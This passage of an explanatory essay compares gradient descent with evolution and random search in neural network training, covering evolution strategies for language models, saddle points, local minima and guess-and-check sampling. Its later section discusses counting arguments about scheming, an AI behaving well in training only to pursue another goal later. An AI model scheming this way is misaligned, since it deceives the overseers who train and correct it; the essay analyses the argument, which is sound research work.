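This ratio gets worse as networks grow. In a network with n parameters, a random direction of length 1 can be split into n parts at right angles to each other, one of which lies along the gradient. The squares of their lengths add up to 1, and because the direction is random, each square is 1/n on average. The part along the gradient is therefore typically about 1/√n long, or about 1/31,600 for a billion parameters.

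On an even slope, a mutation as long as a gradient step would change the loss by only about 1/31,600 as much, and half the time it would raise it. Curvature makes mutations even less effective, because nearly all of their movement is sideways, and sideways movement in a valley goes up the walls. Suppose the loss is a round bowl in n dimensions. With the best possible mutation size, the strict search reduces its distance from the bottom by a fraction of about 0.2/n per trial. Halving the distance takes about 3.4n trials, or 3.4 billion for a billion parameters, whereas a single gradient step of the right length goes straight to the bottom.

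That step also takes little computation. *Backpropagation*, the standard way to calculate a gradient, gives the slope for every parameter using roughly twice as much computation as running the network once. Measuring the slopes by changing one parameter at a time would mean running the network a billion times.

### Tuning language models with thirty variants

These figures suggest that nobody could train a large language model by random changes. But Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, did so with only 30 variants per round. They started with *pretrained* models, which had already learned from large amounts of text, and fine-tuned them for a particular task. Their method is a simple kind of *evolution strategy*:

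1. Make 30 copies of the model and add small random numbers to all the parameters of each.
2. Score every copy on the task.
3. Change the original by a weighted average of the 30 random changes. Copies that scored above average get positive weights and those below average get negative ones.
4. Discard the copies and repeat.

In this method, a negative weight moves the model away from whatever made a copy worse, whereas natural selection makes no use of the direction in which a failed organism differed.

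The task was Countdown, in which the model uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target, such as 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. Qiu and colleagues compared evolution strategies with PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement learning methods that sample the model's answers and use gradients to make the better ones more likely. All the methods tested the same number of answers. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved.

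| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO (30 answers per question) | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 35.3 | 38.8 | 51.6 |
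| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

A separate team, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), found a smaller advantage in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*. They trained a Qwen model with four billion parameters on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension, again with 30 variants. After 300 rounds, the evolution strategy beat GRPO on every task, by 1.5 to 5.2 percentage points, though after 100 rounds it was still nearly 7 points behind in chemistry. Random changes can therefore compete with gradients here, but they don't always win by the margins in the table.

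### Why so few trials are enough

In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with seven billion parameters on small Sudoku puzzles. The original model kept improving even during long stretches when all 30 copies were worse than it, so its improvement did not depend on a lucky copy that beat it.

Their explanation is that in so many dimensions, random changes all have almost exactly the same length. Each change therefore does about the same damage through sideways movement, so the differences in score show which copies moved slightly in a useful direction. Averaging the changes keeps the useful part and cancels much of the rest. With their settings, the model moves about one-eleventh as far as each copy did. If damage grows with the square of the distance, the damage to the model is about 1/120 of the damage to each copy, while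 its useful movement can be up to half that of a typical copy.

Dailey and colleagues also tried replacing the averaging with a short move towards the best of the 30 copies, ignoring the others. This is closer to what the weasel program does, and the model improved more slowly. Smaller random changes produced more copies that beat the original but slowed overall progress. A tiny change makes a model gain or lose a few answers haphazardly, and this hides the small differences that show which way to move it.

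Even after averaging, most of the movement is useless. The useful part of a step has length α at most, where α is the step size, while the sideways part has length

α√(n/N)

for N copies. With seven billion parameters and 30 copies, the model moves about 15,000 times as far sideways as it does uphill in score. Hoy and colleagues' measurements fit this picture remarkably well. If their scores had been meaningless and the model had simply wandered at random, the formula predicts that after 100 rounds it would have ended up 86.6 units from where it began. The actual distance was 87.3, compared with 1.0 for GRPO.

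The model still learns because sideways movements in different rounds partly cancel, while useful ones add up. Over T rounds, total sideways movement grows with √T and total useful movement with T, as long as the useful direction stays the same. In Hoy and colleagues' experiment, sideways movement is at least 11,500 times as large as useful movement in one round, but the ratio could fall to about 1,150 after 100 rounds. The gains accumulate because each round starts from the model the previous round produced.

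This sideways movement would ruin the model if the loss curved equally in every direction. Dailey and colleagues calculate that the harm depends on the total curvature of the landscape divided by the number of copies. The number of parameters doesn't matter in itself, because movement in a flat direction does no harm. If the loss of a pretrained model is flat in nearly every direction, thirty copies are enough, and in the Sudoku experiment the gain per round stopped rising at about thirty copies. Qiu and colleagues had made the related suggestion that fine-tuning needs changes in relatively few independent directions.

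Directions that are flat for the task being trained can still affect performance on something else. Hoy and colleagues trained their model on the four tasks in turn and then tested its general knowledge. Its score fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with the evolution strategy but rose slightly, to 78.3%, with GRPO.

Training with small populations also seems to depend on starting from a model that already works. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, trained a language model from scratch with populations of between two and 1,048,576, and concluded that training from scratch needs large populations. With the largest, their model predicted text slightly better than one trained by plain gradient descent, needing 3.40 bits per character rather than 3.58. However, the two models had different designs, so the comparison doesn't show which training method is better.

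### Evolution as an analogy for training

Writers on AI safety disagree about how much we can learn about trained networks from evolution, and part of the dispute is about the kinds of search that evolution and training use. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that humans don't explicitly pursue genetic fitness, although natural selection favoured it in their ancestors. He infers that training a network to have a low loss, however precisely we define the loss, doesn't by itself produce a network that aims at a low loss. The argument requires only a process that keeps whatever scores well, regardless of why, so it doesn't depend on random mutation.

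Quintin Pope objected in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that evolution and gradient descent search for different things. Evolution selects genes, which set up a brain and its ways of learning. The brain learns most of what it knows during life, and nearly all of that is lost at death unless culture passes it on. In the terms used here, evolution was cumulative for genes but, before culture, hardly at all for knowledge. Gradient descent adjusts the network that does the task, and the network keeps what it has learned. Pope therefore attributes the sudden rise in human abilities to culture, which let people build on what earlier generations had learned. He doesn't expect the same jump in AI training because it has no such losses to overcome.

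Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue in *AI is easy to control* (2023) that gradient descent has access to the inside of the network, while evolution selects organisms only by how well they do. They expect training to dismantle harmful hidden circuits and reuse their parts to lower the loss.

Whitelam and colleagues' result weakens this second argument. A search that uses only the loss moves, on average, in the same direction as one that calculates the gradient, so access to the internals makes the search much faster and steadier without changing its aim. If machinery has no effect on the loss, its gradient is zero and gradient descent doesn't change it. Random mutation would gradually scramble it, as the evolution strategy seems to have done to general knowledge.

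Pope's first argument is unaffected, because it is about what the search adjusts and what it keeps. It is a good reason not to infer the pace of AI progress from human history. But it doesn't rebut Yudkowsky's narrower point, since a search can adjust a network directly and still keep whatever scores well for the wrong reasons.

### What depends on chance and what depends on keeping gains

Suppose a search has to halve its distance from the bottom of the round bowl in 100 dimensions. Gradient descent can do it in one step. Random mutation that keeps improvements takes about 340 trials. Independent draws from the region within the starting distance take about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, because halving the radius of a ball in 100 dimensions divides its volume by 2¹⁰⁰. Choosing directions at random multiplies the work by a factor proportional to the number of dimensions, but the work grows exponentially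 with that number if the search doesn't keep its gains.

Dawkins's claim that small gains can add up to results beyond the reach of chance therefore doesn't need random variation. If each dial of the combination lock had an arrow showing which way to turn it, a thief could turn all the dials one notch at a time and open the lock in at most five moves, however many dials it had. The arrows wouldn't help her if she spun all the dials at random after each look.

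His argument that this can happen without a designer does need undirected variation. A bacterium can't calculate a gradient, and with random copying errors it doesn't need to. Random trials also work where there is no gradient, for example when the score is a count of correct answers and so changes in jumps. The Avida lineages that crossed a fitness valley through a harmful mutation also relied on chance, because always taking the steepest way up would have ruled out that mutation.

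## Local minima in the training of large neural networks

Gradient descent moves downhill, so it can stop at a local minimum much as an adaptive walk stops at a local peak. In the late 1980s and early 1990s this seemed a serious problem. Networks were small, and a network that learned well from one set of random starting parameters might fail from another. According to *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues, 2014), this unreliability helped push many researchers towards methods with a *convex* loss, which has no local minima to get stuck in. People who later trained larger networks noticed that repeated runs gave very similar performance.

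### The saddle-point argument

In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) explained this with an argument like Fisher's about peaks. They classify each stationary point (which they call a critical point) by its *index*, the fraction of directions in which the loss curves downwards, so a local minimum has index 0.

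The smallest possible example is a network with two parameters, v and w, in successive layers. The network multiplies its input by both and should output 1 for an input of 1, so the loss is (1 − vw)². At v = w = 0, the gradient is zero and the loss is 1. From there, the loss falls if v and w both increase or both decrease, and rises if they move in opposite directions, so the point is a saddle with index 1/2.

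Fisher's count treated the directions as independent, but Dauphin and colleagues relied on *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces*, in which the physicists Bray and Dean (2006) calculated how the index depends on height in a smooth random landscape. At a stationary point of average height, the curvatures form a semicircular distribution centred on zero, so half of them are negative. At lower points the whole semicircle shifts towards positive values, and below a certain height nearly all stationary points are minima. We can work out the typical index at each height from their formula.

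| Height of the stationary point | Directions that lead down |
|---|---|
| Average | 50% |
| Halfway from average to the threshold | 20% |
| Nine-tenths of the way to the threshold | 2% |
| At the threshold or below | 0% |

If a network with a million parameters had such a landscape, a typical stationary point nine-tenths of the way down would still have about 19,000 downhill directions.

In an ordinary random matrix, the chance that all N curvatures are positive shrinks exponentially with N². Bray and Dean show that at stationary points it shrinks exponentially only with N, because the whole semicircle of curvatures can shift. A large enough landscape therefore still has exponentially many minima, but most of them lie at about the same low height.

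Dauphin and colleagues tested this by training small neural networks on shrunken images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. They searched for stationary points near the paths that training had taken and, for the digits, also near random parameter settings. As predicted, points with a higher loss had a higher index. The evidence is limited because each search finds a stationary point close to where it starts. Bray and Dean had warned that similar searches in models of glass might give a biased sample.

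Saddles can still delay training. Suppose v and w both start at 0.001 in the two-parameter network, with η = 0.1. At first each step multiplies them by about 1.2. The loss stays above 0.9 for 29 steps, then falls below 0.1 by step 40. At step 25, the network would look stuck in a local minimum.

Dauphin and colleagues saw something similar in a network with seven hidden layers, which stopped improving at an error of 1.0. When they switched to a method designed to escape saddles, the error fell to 0.57, below the previous record of 0.69. So the network hadn't been in a local minimum, but a long, shallow valley could have stalled it as easily as a saddle.

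### A model borrowed from magnets

Choromanska and colleagues tried to prove that large networks have this kind of landscape. They simplified the loss until it matched the energy of a *spin glass*, a physics model of a magnet whose parts are irregularly aligned. In a large spin glass, nearly all local minima lie in a narrow band just above the lowest possible energy.

They also trained 1,000 networks at each of five sizes, from 25 to 500 hidden units, on shrunken images of digits. The smaller networks often ended with a high loss, while the losses of the larger ones were closer together.

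The experiment is more convincing than the proof, which Choromanska and colleagues admit depends on "possibly unrealistic" assumptions. In a network with 500 hidden units, each pixel reaches the output by 500 routes. The model gives each route its own unrelated random input, even though all 500 carry the same pixel. It also makes routes active at random, when in a real network this depends on the image. By the end of the derivation, the part of the formula that training would change no longer contains the correct answers, so the model has no task to learn.

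In *Open Problem*, Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous (2015) asked whether anyone could drop some of these assumptions. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), more recent work has given up deriving explicit links between networks and spin glasses, and instead studies spin-glass-like landscapes as simplified settings for gradient descent.

### More parameters than examples

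A better explanation is that large networks reach a low training loss because they have more parameters than they need, which researchers call *over-parameterisation*. Suppose there are N training examples and the last hidden layer has at least N units. If we hold the earlier layers fixed, the output is a weighted sum of these units' responses, so fitting the examples means solving N linear equations with at least N unknown weights. These equations have an exact solution for any target outputs, provided that no example's responses are a weighted sum of the other examples' responses. The loss is also bowl-shaped in these weights, so gradient descent on them alone would reach zero loss.

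In practice, gradient descent changes all the layers at once, which makes it harder to prove that training succeeds. The proofs reviewed in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* (Ding, Li and Sun, 2019) require a number of neurons that grows at least as fast as N⁶, where N is the number of training examples. For a thousand examples, that is on the order of 10¹⁸ neurons. In such a wide network, each parameter barely has to move, so the hidden units' responses stay close to their initial values and the loss keeps its bowl shape. Real networks are far narrower, and their hidden units change a great deal. Developers also usually train large language models on more words than the models have parameters, so the counting argument doesn't show that these models can fit all their training text.

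Extra parameters also connect solutions that would otherwise be separate. In the two-parameter network, v = w = 1 and v = w = −1 both have zero loss, but any path between them passes through vw = 0, where the loss is 1. With a second unit, the loss is (1 − v₁w₁ − v₂w₂)², which stays at zero as long as v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ = 1. So v₁ and w₁ can fall from 1 to 0 while v₂w₂ rises from 0 to 1, and then continue from 0 to −1 while v₂w₂ returns to 0.

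*Connections between physics, mathematics and deep learning* (2018) reports evidence that a nearly level path usually connects the different minima that training finds in real networks. This suggests that the minima belong to one connected valley rather than separate hollows. But researchers looked for these paths between solutions they already had, so the paths don't show that training will reach the valley from every starting point.

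### Minima that trap training

Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu (2016), in *Local minima in training of neural networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. It has a single *ReLU* unit, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The network computes

f(x) = v × ReLU(wx + b) + c,

and its loss is the sum of squared errors on five examples. With w = 1, b = −3, v = 1 and c = 0, it gives these outputs.

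| Input x | Correct output | Network's output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | 0 | 9 |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 9 |

The loss is 18, and no small change lowers it. The unit is off for the last two examples, so only c affects them, and c = 0 is already the best compromise between −3 and 3. Small changes to w, b or v can't help, because they affect only the three examples that the network already gets right. But w = −7 and b = −4, with v and c as before, give a loss of 14. To reach those values, the unit would have to switch from responding to high inputs to responding to low ones, which raises the loss on the way.

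A second unit can remove the trap. Suppose it computes ReLU(−x) and its output weight is zero, so it has no effect yet. It responds only to the input −1, so raising its output weight to 3 corrects the last example, and the loss falls steadily from 18 to 9. This is the same kind of escape as a detour through another gene. But it works only if the new unit responds differently to the two examples the network gets wrong, and a unit that outputs zero for all five examples would not help.

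In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) measured how often training ends at a *spurious* minimum, meaning that a lower one exists elsewhere. They trained student networks to copy teacher networks of up to 20 ReLU units, with 1,000 random starts for each pair of student and teacher sizes. The table shows the results.

| Units in the teacher | Same number in the student | One extra | Two extra |
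|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | 0% |
| 18 | 90.0% | 36.9% | 0% |

These results count against the simple version of the saddle-point argument. A student with 18 units has 324 parameters and one with eight has 64, but the larger student gets stuck far more often. More dimensions don't help if the task grows with them, but having more parameters than the task requires does. Adding 36 parameters to the 18-unit student eliminated the failures.

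Most of these minima are also not very bad. When both networks had 20 units, 94% of students got stuck, with an average loss of 0.033. Always guessing the teacher's average output would give a loss of about 3.4, so the stuck students had removed about 99% of that error.

*Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) proves that adding one or two neurons turns several families of spurious minima into saddles. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) finds that when the teacher and student networks are the same size, training ends at a few distinct levels of loss, each belonging to a family of minima. With a 17-unit teacher, adding two extra units to the student removed most of them.

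Even so, extra width doesn't rule out bad minima. Ding and colleagues disproved a well-known claim that a network with one hidden layer has none if it has at least as many hidden units as training examples. They constructed bad minima in networks of any depth and width, although for common smooth units their most general result requires specially chosen target outputs. In a wide network, bad minima can occur only where the hidden units' responses fail the condition for an exact fit, for example because many units have become copies of one another. They stress that networks with bad minima aren't necessarily hard to train.

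Bad local minima are easier to find in networks with ReLU units. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018) prove in *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* that infinitely many exist for almost all practical datasets. Neither proof shows how often training ends up in one.

Świrszcz and colleagues show that gradient descent can get stuck in local minima quite often in very small networks. They chose four points in two classes that no straight line can separate. Gradient descent learned to classify them in 16% of runs with two ReLU units, 66% with four and 86% with seven. The network with seven units still failed in 14% of runs, though it had nearly 30 parameters to fit four examples.

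### From one saddle to the next

Recent work focuses more on the order in which a network learns things than on whether it gets stuck. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes *saddle-to-saddle* training, which occurs when the starting parameters are very small. The loss stays level for a long time near one saddle, drops sharply, and levels off again near the next. The network computes a more complex function at each stage.

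Researchers understand this best in linear networks, whose units only add up their weighted inputs. The relation between inputs and outputs can be split into independent patterns of different strengths. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proves that such a network learns the patterns one at a time, strongest first, and that the wait for each is inversely proportional to its strength, so a pattern one-tenth as strong takes ten times as long to appear. The wait also grows logarithmically as the starting parameters get smaller. In the two-parameter network, starting ten times closer to zero adds only about 13 steps.

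Adding layers can make training take much longer to leave a saddle. In *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, Kawaguchi proved that linear networks have no bad local minima at any depth, but that deeper ones have saddles where no direction curves downwards. For example, adding a third layer to the two-parameter network changes the loss to (1 − uvw)². With all three parameters starting at 0.001, training takes about 5,000 steps to leave the saddle instead of about 30. Starting ten times closer to zero takes ten times as long.

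Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, find that the randomness of ordinary training doesn't fundamentally change the sequence of saddles a deep linear network passes through, although we might expect it to help the network escape a saddle.

It is less clear how far this picture applies to language models. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* says that nobody has yet established that deeper networks in general show saddle-to-saddle behaviour throughout training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that nobody has yet established a link between this behaviour and the way parts of realistic transformers, the usual design for language models, come to specialise. It also describes experiments in which gradual improvements in many parts of a network combined to produce a sudden jump in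 performance. A plateau followed by a sharp drop in loss is therefore weak evidence of a saddle.

### What a low loss leaves open

A network can reach a very low training loss without learning what its developers wanted. The argument that wide networks can fit their examples applies to any target outputs, including random ones. Suppose a network trains on 5,000 of the 10,000 possible sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. It could reach zero loss by learning to carry digits or by memorising the 5,000 answers, so we can't tell from the training loss which it has done. Only the first method would work on the other 5,000 sums.

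Choromanska and colleagues found that the correlation between training loss and performance on new examples also fell as networks grew, from 0.76 with 25 hidden units to 0.41 with 500. They concluded that searching for the lowest possible training loss isn't useful in practice.

A language model can also have a low average loss while lacking a particular skill. Suppose the skill matters for one word in 100,000, and having it raises the model's probability for the right word from 1% to 90%. The loss on that word falls by ln 90, or about 4.5, but the average loss falls by only 0.000045. If the average loss is about 2, hardly anyone would notice the difference.

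Because the effect on the average is so small, gradient descent also changes the parameters involved only slowly. If language models resemble linear networks in this way, rare skills will tend to appear late. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) points out that training stops when the computing budget runs out, and the final model lacks whatever has not emerged by then. A model can therefore lack a skill even if no local minimum prevents it from learning that skill.

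## Whether training finds networks that random sampling would not

Researchers call single-step selection for neural networks *guess and check*. They redraw all the parameters at random until the network gets every training example right. This is far too slow for any large task, but it lets them measure how well networks do on new examples just because they fit the training examples. If these networks do as well as ones trained by gradient descent, the only advantage of gradient descent is speed.

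### Drawing networks until one fits

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, tested guess and check, which draws a network's parameters at random until the network fits the training data. Their network had just over 10,000 parameters, each drawn from between −1 and 1, and had to tell two kinds of image apart after seeing between 2 and 32 examples. It was large enough to get every training example right and all 10,000 test images wrong. Yet the networks found this way did well on the test images, about as well as trained networks with a similar loss. To explain this, they proposed the *volume hypothesis*: among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that also work on new data take up far more space than those that don't. If so, almost any method that finds a fit would probably find one that works on new data.

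In slides about the work, Chiang and colleagues say that training would do much better if the comparison were not restricted to networks "with a similar loss", because most of the guessed networks had higher losses.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found another problem, which is that starting parameters between −1 and 1 are unusually large and make the network's outputs large too. As soon as such a network gets its examples right, its loss is close to zero and training nearly stops. Peleg and Hein compared 2,000 networks from each method, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting range, trained networks got 83.6% of new images right and guessed ones 82.8%. With standard starting values, trained networks got 96.3% right. Guess and check did not improve, because rescaling a layer doesn't change which digit this kind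 of network predicts.

Training also improved nearly all the guessed networks that already fitted all 16 images, making them better at new images. Guessing stops at the first network with no mistakes, but training can lower the loss further by moving the network further from making a mistake. Making the network wider improved trained networks but made little difference to guessed ones. Making it deeper improved neither, at least with so few examples.

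### More training images

Drawing random networks until one fits the training data can't go far beyond a few dozen examples. If each network did no better than a coin toss on each image, fitting 32 images would take about four billion draws. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, therefore estimated what this search would find without running it. They wanted to explain why another team, using larger training sets, had found that typical networks that fit the data do about as well as trained ones.

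The study used networks whose parameters can only be +1 or −1, so the smallest, with 75,958 parameters, has 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible settings. A program explores these settings by flipping a few parameters at a time. It records how often it has reached each combination of training and test accuracy, and applies a penalty that makes it less likely to return to combinations it has reached often. Eventually it visits all the combinations about equally often, and the size of each one's penalty shows how common that combination is among the possible settings.

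The table gives the percentage of new images that the smallest network classified correctly, with ten classes to choose from.

| Training images | Digits, random | Digits, trained | Clothing, random | Clothing, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

The gap narrows from 30 percentage points to 13.5 for digits, and from 27 to 9 for clothing. Pakman and colleagues conclude that training's advantage generally shrinks as the data grow. However, both kinds of network make fewer mistakes with more data. On digits, the random networks made 1.7 times as many mistakes as the trained ones with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. It is therefore hard to tell whether the two methods would ever become equally good.

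We can also use the table to estimate how long guess and check would take. Take all the random networks that fit the first 300 images. The share of them that also get the next image right is just their average accuracy on new images. If that accuracy rises as the training set grows, it is at most 75% up to the 600th image, so each image from the 301st to the 600th multiplies the expected number of draws by at least 1/0.75. Doing the same for the earlier images gives at least

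(1/0.285)³⁰ × (1/0.666)²⁷⁰ × (1/0.75)³⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10¹⁰¹ draws

to fit 600 images of digits. Even the program that estimated this needed hundreds of millions of steps, and it could work only because each step began where the last one ended.

### Which functions training prefers

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues asked whether training and random sampling would choose the same functions. They trained a million networks to tell odd digits from even ones, using 10,000 images. They counted two networks as computing the same function if both gave the same answers on 100 test images, which allows 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, different functions. They then compared how often each function appeared among the trained networks with an estimate of how often it would appear among random networks that fit the same training data.

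Trained networks got 1.88% of the test images wrong on average, and the estimate for random networks that fit the training data was 1.61%. In both cases, the same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability. If every function that fits the training data were equally likely, a typical network would get about half the test images wrong, and only about one in 10²⁵ would make three mistakes or fewer.

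Random parameters tend to produce simple functions because many different settings produce the same simple function. An extreme case is a single unit that takes a number x and outputs "yes" if wx + b is positive. There are 1,024 ways to assign yes or no to the numbers 1 to 10, but this unit can produce only 20 of them, because its output can switch at most once as x increases. A larger network can produce the other patterns, but only if several units have the right combination of parameters, which seldom happens at random. The preference for simple functions comes from the network's design. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) could reproduce Chiang and colleagues' result with a different loss, but not with a network designed to lack this preference.

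Mingard and colleagues estimated what random sampling would find with a mathematical approximation, rather than by drawing random networks that fit the 10,000 images. The approximation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and Peleg and Hein object that it therefore doesn't apply to practical ones. The agreement between sampling and training also doesn't mean that they are equally fast. If random networks that fit the data get 1.61% of new images wrong, and more when they have seen fewer examples, fitting all 10,000 images would take at least (1/0.9839)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ draws, or about 10⁷⁰. Mingard and colleagues ran gradient descent on this task a million times. So even where training chooses among the fitting functions much as sampling would, it finds one in a feasible time only because it keeps partial progress.

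### Random changes and random choices

Some methods described as random still build on earlier progress. In *RSO* (random search optimization), Tripathi and Singh (2020) trained a network without gradients by changing one parameter at a time. For each parameter, they drew a random amount and measured the loss with that amount added, with it subtracted, and with the parameter unchanged. They kept whichever value gave the lowest loss before moving to the next parameter. After 50 passes through the network, it recognised 99.12% of handwritten digits, compared with 99.27% for gradient descent. On small colour photographs it scored 81.8%, compared with 82.9% for gradient descent.

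This is cumulative selection, because each trial starts from the parameters kept from earlier trials. Changing one parameter at a time also avoids much of the sideways movement that makes random changes to a whole network inefficient. When Tripathi and Singh changed every parameter at once, accuracy on the digits reached only 94.5% after the same number of trials.

The method is still much slower than gradient descent. The digit network has about 12,000 parameters, so 50 passes with three measurements per parameter take about 1.8 million measurements of the loss. Gradient descent reached the same accuracy in fewer than 600 steps, using batches of the same size. If each step takes about as much computation as three measurements, gradient descent needed about one-thousandth of the computation.

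In *Slot Machines*, Aladago and Torresani (2021) give each connection in a network a few random values and choose one of them, without ever changing the values. With two values per connection, the network classified 97.0% of handwritten digits correctly, and with eight it classified 98.2%. With only one value per connection, and so nothing to choose between, it did no better than guessing.

Good combinations exist because there are so many to choose from. This network has 266,200 connections, so two possible values for each give 2²⁶⁶²⁰⁰ networks, or about 10⁸⁰¹³⁴. Even if only one random network in 10⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰ were good, we would expect about 10¹³⁴ good ones among them. But a combination chosen at random would be no more likely to be good than a newly drawn random network. Aladago and Torresani find good combinations by keeping the values fixed and giving each one a score. Each connection uses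 its highest-scoring value, and gradient descent adjusts all the scores, so progress accumulates in them.

### The chance of drawing a language model

For a language model, we can at least ask how likely a random draw would be to produce the model that training found. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measure the region of parameter settings around a trained network that behave almost exactly as it does:

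1. Start at the trained parameters and pick a random direction.
2. Move in that direction until the network's predictions differ from the original's by a set amount. The amount they usually chose means that the altered network gives about 1% less probability, on average, to the words the original would predict.
3. Repeat this in many directions.
4. Use the distances to calculate the size of the region, counting each part according to how likely the random starting values are to fall there.

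The main difficulty is that the region is long in some directions but very short in most, so a random direction hardly ever points along a long one. Scherlis and Belrose reduce this problem by favouring directions that are probably long, judging by records from training. The method almost never overestimates the probability by much, but can underestimate it enormously.

For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, the estimate is one in 10³⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 1 followed by 360 million zeros. Random sampling would need that many draws on average. If every atom in the observable universe were a computer that had tested 10¹⁸ networks a second since the Big Bang, together they would have made about 10¹¹⁶ draws. That would remove only 116 of the 360 million zeros from the odds.

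A looser standard doesn't help much. The estimates grow roughly as the permitted difference raised to the power n/2, where n is the number of parameters, so allowing ten times as much difference would remove about 15 million zeros and leave about 345 million. The estimate also fell as training went on, so training kept moving to networks that random sampling would have been less likely to produce.

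However, this is the probability of drawing one particular model, and many others might predict text equally well, just as a monkey at a typewriter is more likely to type some English sentence than the weasel line. Nobody knows how much more likely a random draw is to produce any model as good as Pythia than to produce this one. But for random sampling to be practical, all such models together would have to take up nearly 10³⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ times as much space as this one.

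### Counting arguments about scheming

An AI is *scheming* if it behaves well during training only because this helps it pursue some other goal later. Evan Hubinger and Joe Carlsmith have both discussed a *counting argument* for expecting this. Almost any long-term goal could lead an AI to scheme, since behaving well in training could help it gain the power to pursue that goal. Many more possible schemers therefore fit the training data than AIs with roughly the goal their developers intended, so training seems more likely to produce a schemer. Carlsmith prefers a looser version, in which the large number of possible schemers is a reason to take the risk seriously rather than a way to calculate it.

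Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks can't generalize. Far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than succeed on both, yet trained networks often succeed on both. Hubinger answered that we should count the parameter settings or programs that produce each kind of behaviour, instead of counting every function equally.

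Mingard and colleagues' results support Belrose and Pope's objection to equal counting, because equal counting predicts that half the test images will be wrong when the true figure is below 2%. They also give some support to Hubinger's answer, because counting parameter settings predicted fairly well what training would find. But if we count parameter settings, a large number of possible goals is not enough to show that schemers are likely. Suppose there are a million kinds of schemer for every kind of network that doesn't scheme. If a random draw is a billion times less likely to produce a given kind of schemer than a given kind of non-schemer, only about one in a thousand of the networks that fit will be schemers. If it is only a thousand times less likely, nearly all will be. Nobody has measured these probabilities, and for networks with millions of parameters, they could easily differ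 by far more than a factor of a billion.

Scherlis and Belrose tested a simpler kind of hidden failure by training an image classifier to do well on its training data and badly on a separate set of images. By the end of training, the region of similar networks around it was smaller than the region around an ordinary classifier, so a random draw would be less likely to produce it. This is only weak evidence against scheming, because the classifier had no goals and training had rewarded it directly for particular mistakes. A schemer might need only one extra goal to produce all its bad behaviour, and that goal could take up much less of the network than a long list of errors.

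Training also differs from a random draw because gradient descent would have to build a schemer gradually, whereas a random draw could produce a complete one all at once. Early in training, a network that can't yet plan can't behave well for the sake of a later goal. Scheming could still develop if planning and long-term goals each lowered the loss for other reasons, just as parts of EQU in Avida first helped with simpler functions. In that case, training might produce a schemer even if schemers were rare among the networks that fit the data. Without those earlier benefits, it might never produce one, even if most of those networks were schemers.

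## Learning problems where partial solutions earn no credit

Gradient descent can build a solution in stages only if the early stages lower the loss. In some problems they don't, and the best-studied of these is *parity*. In one example, a panel has 100 switches and a lamp. Ten of the switches control the lamp, which is on exactly when an odd number of them are up. A network is trained on many random settings of the panel, each paired with the state of the lamp, to predict the lamp from the switches.

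Suppose the learner has found nine of the ten switches that control the lamp. The tenth switch is up half the time, and flipping it always changes the lamp, so a learner that knows the other nine still predicts the lamp no better than one that knows none, which is right half the time. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) give the general rule in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. If the inputs are random, the parity of any set except the right one has no correlation with the answer.

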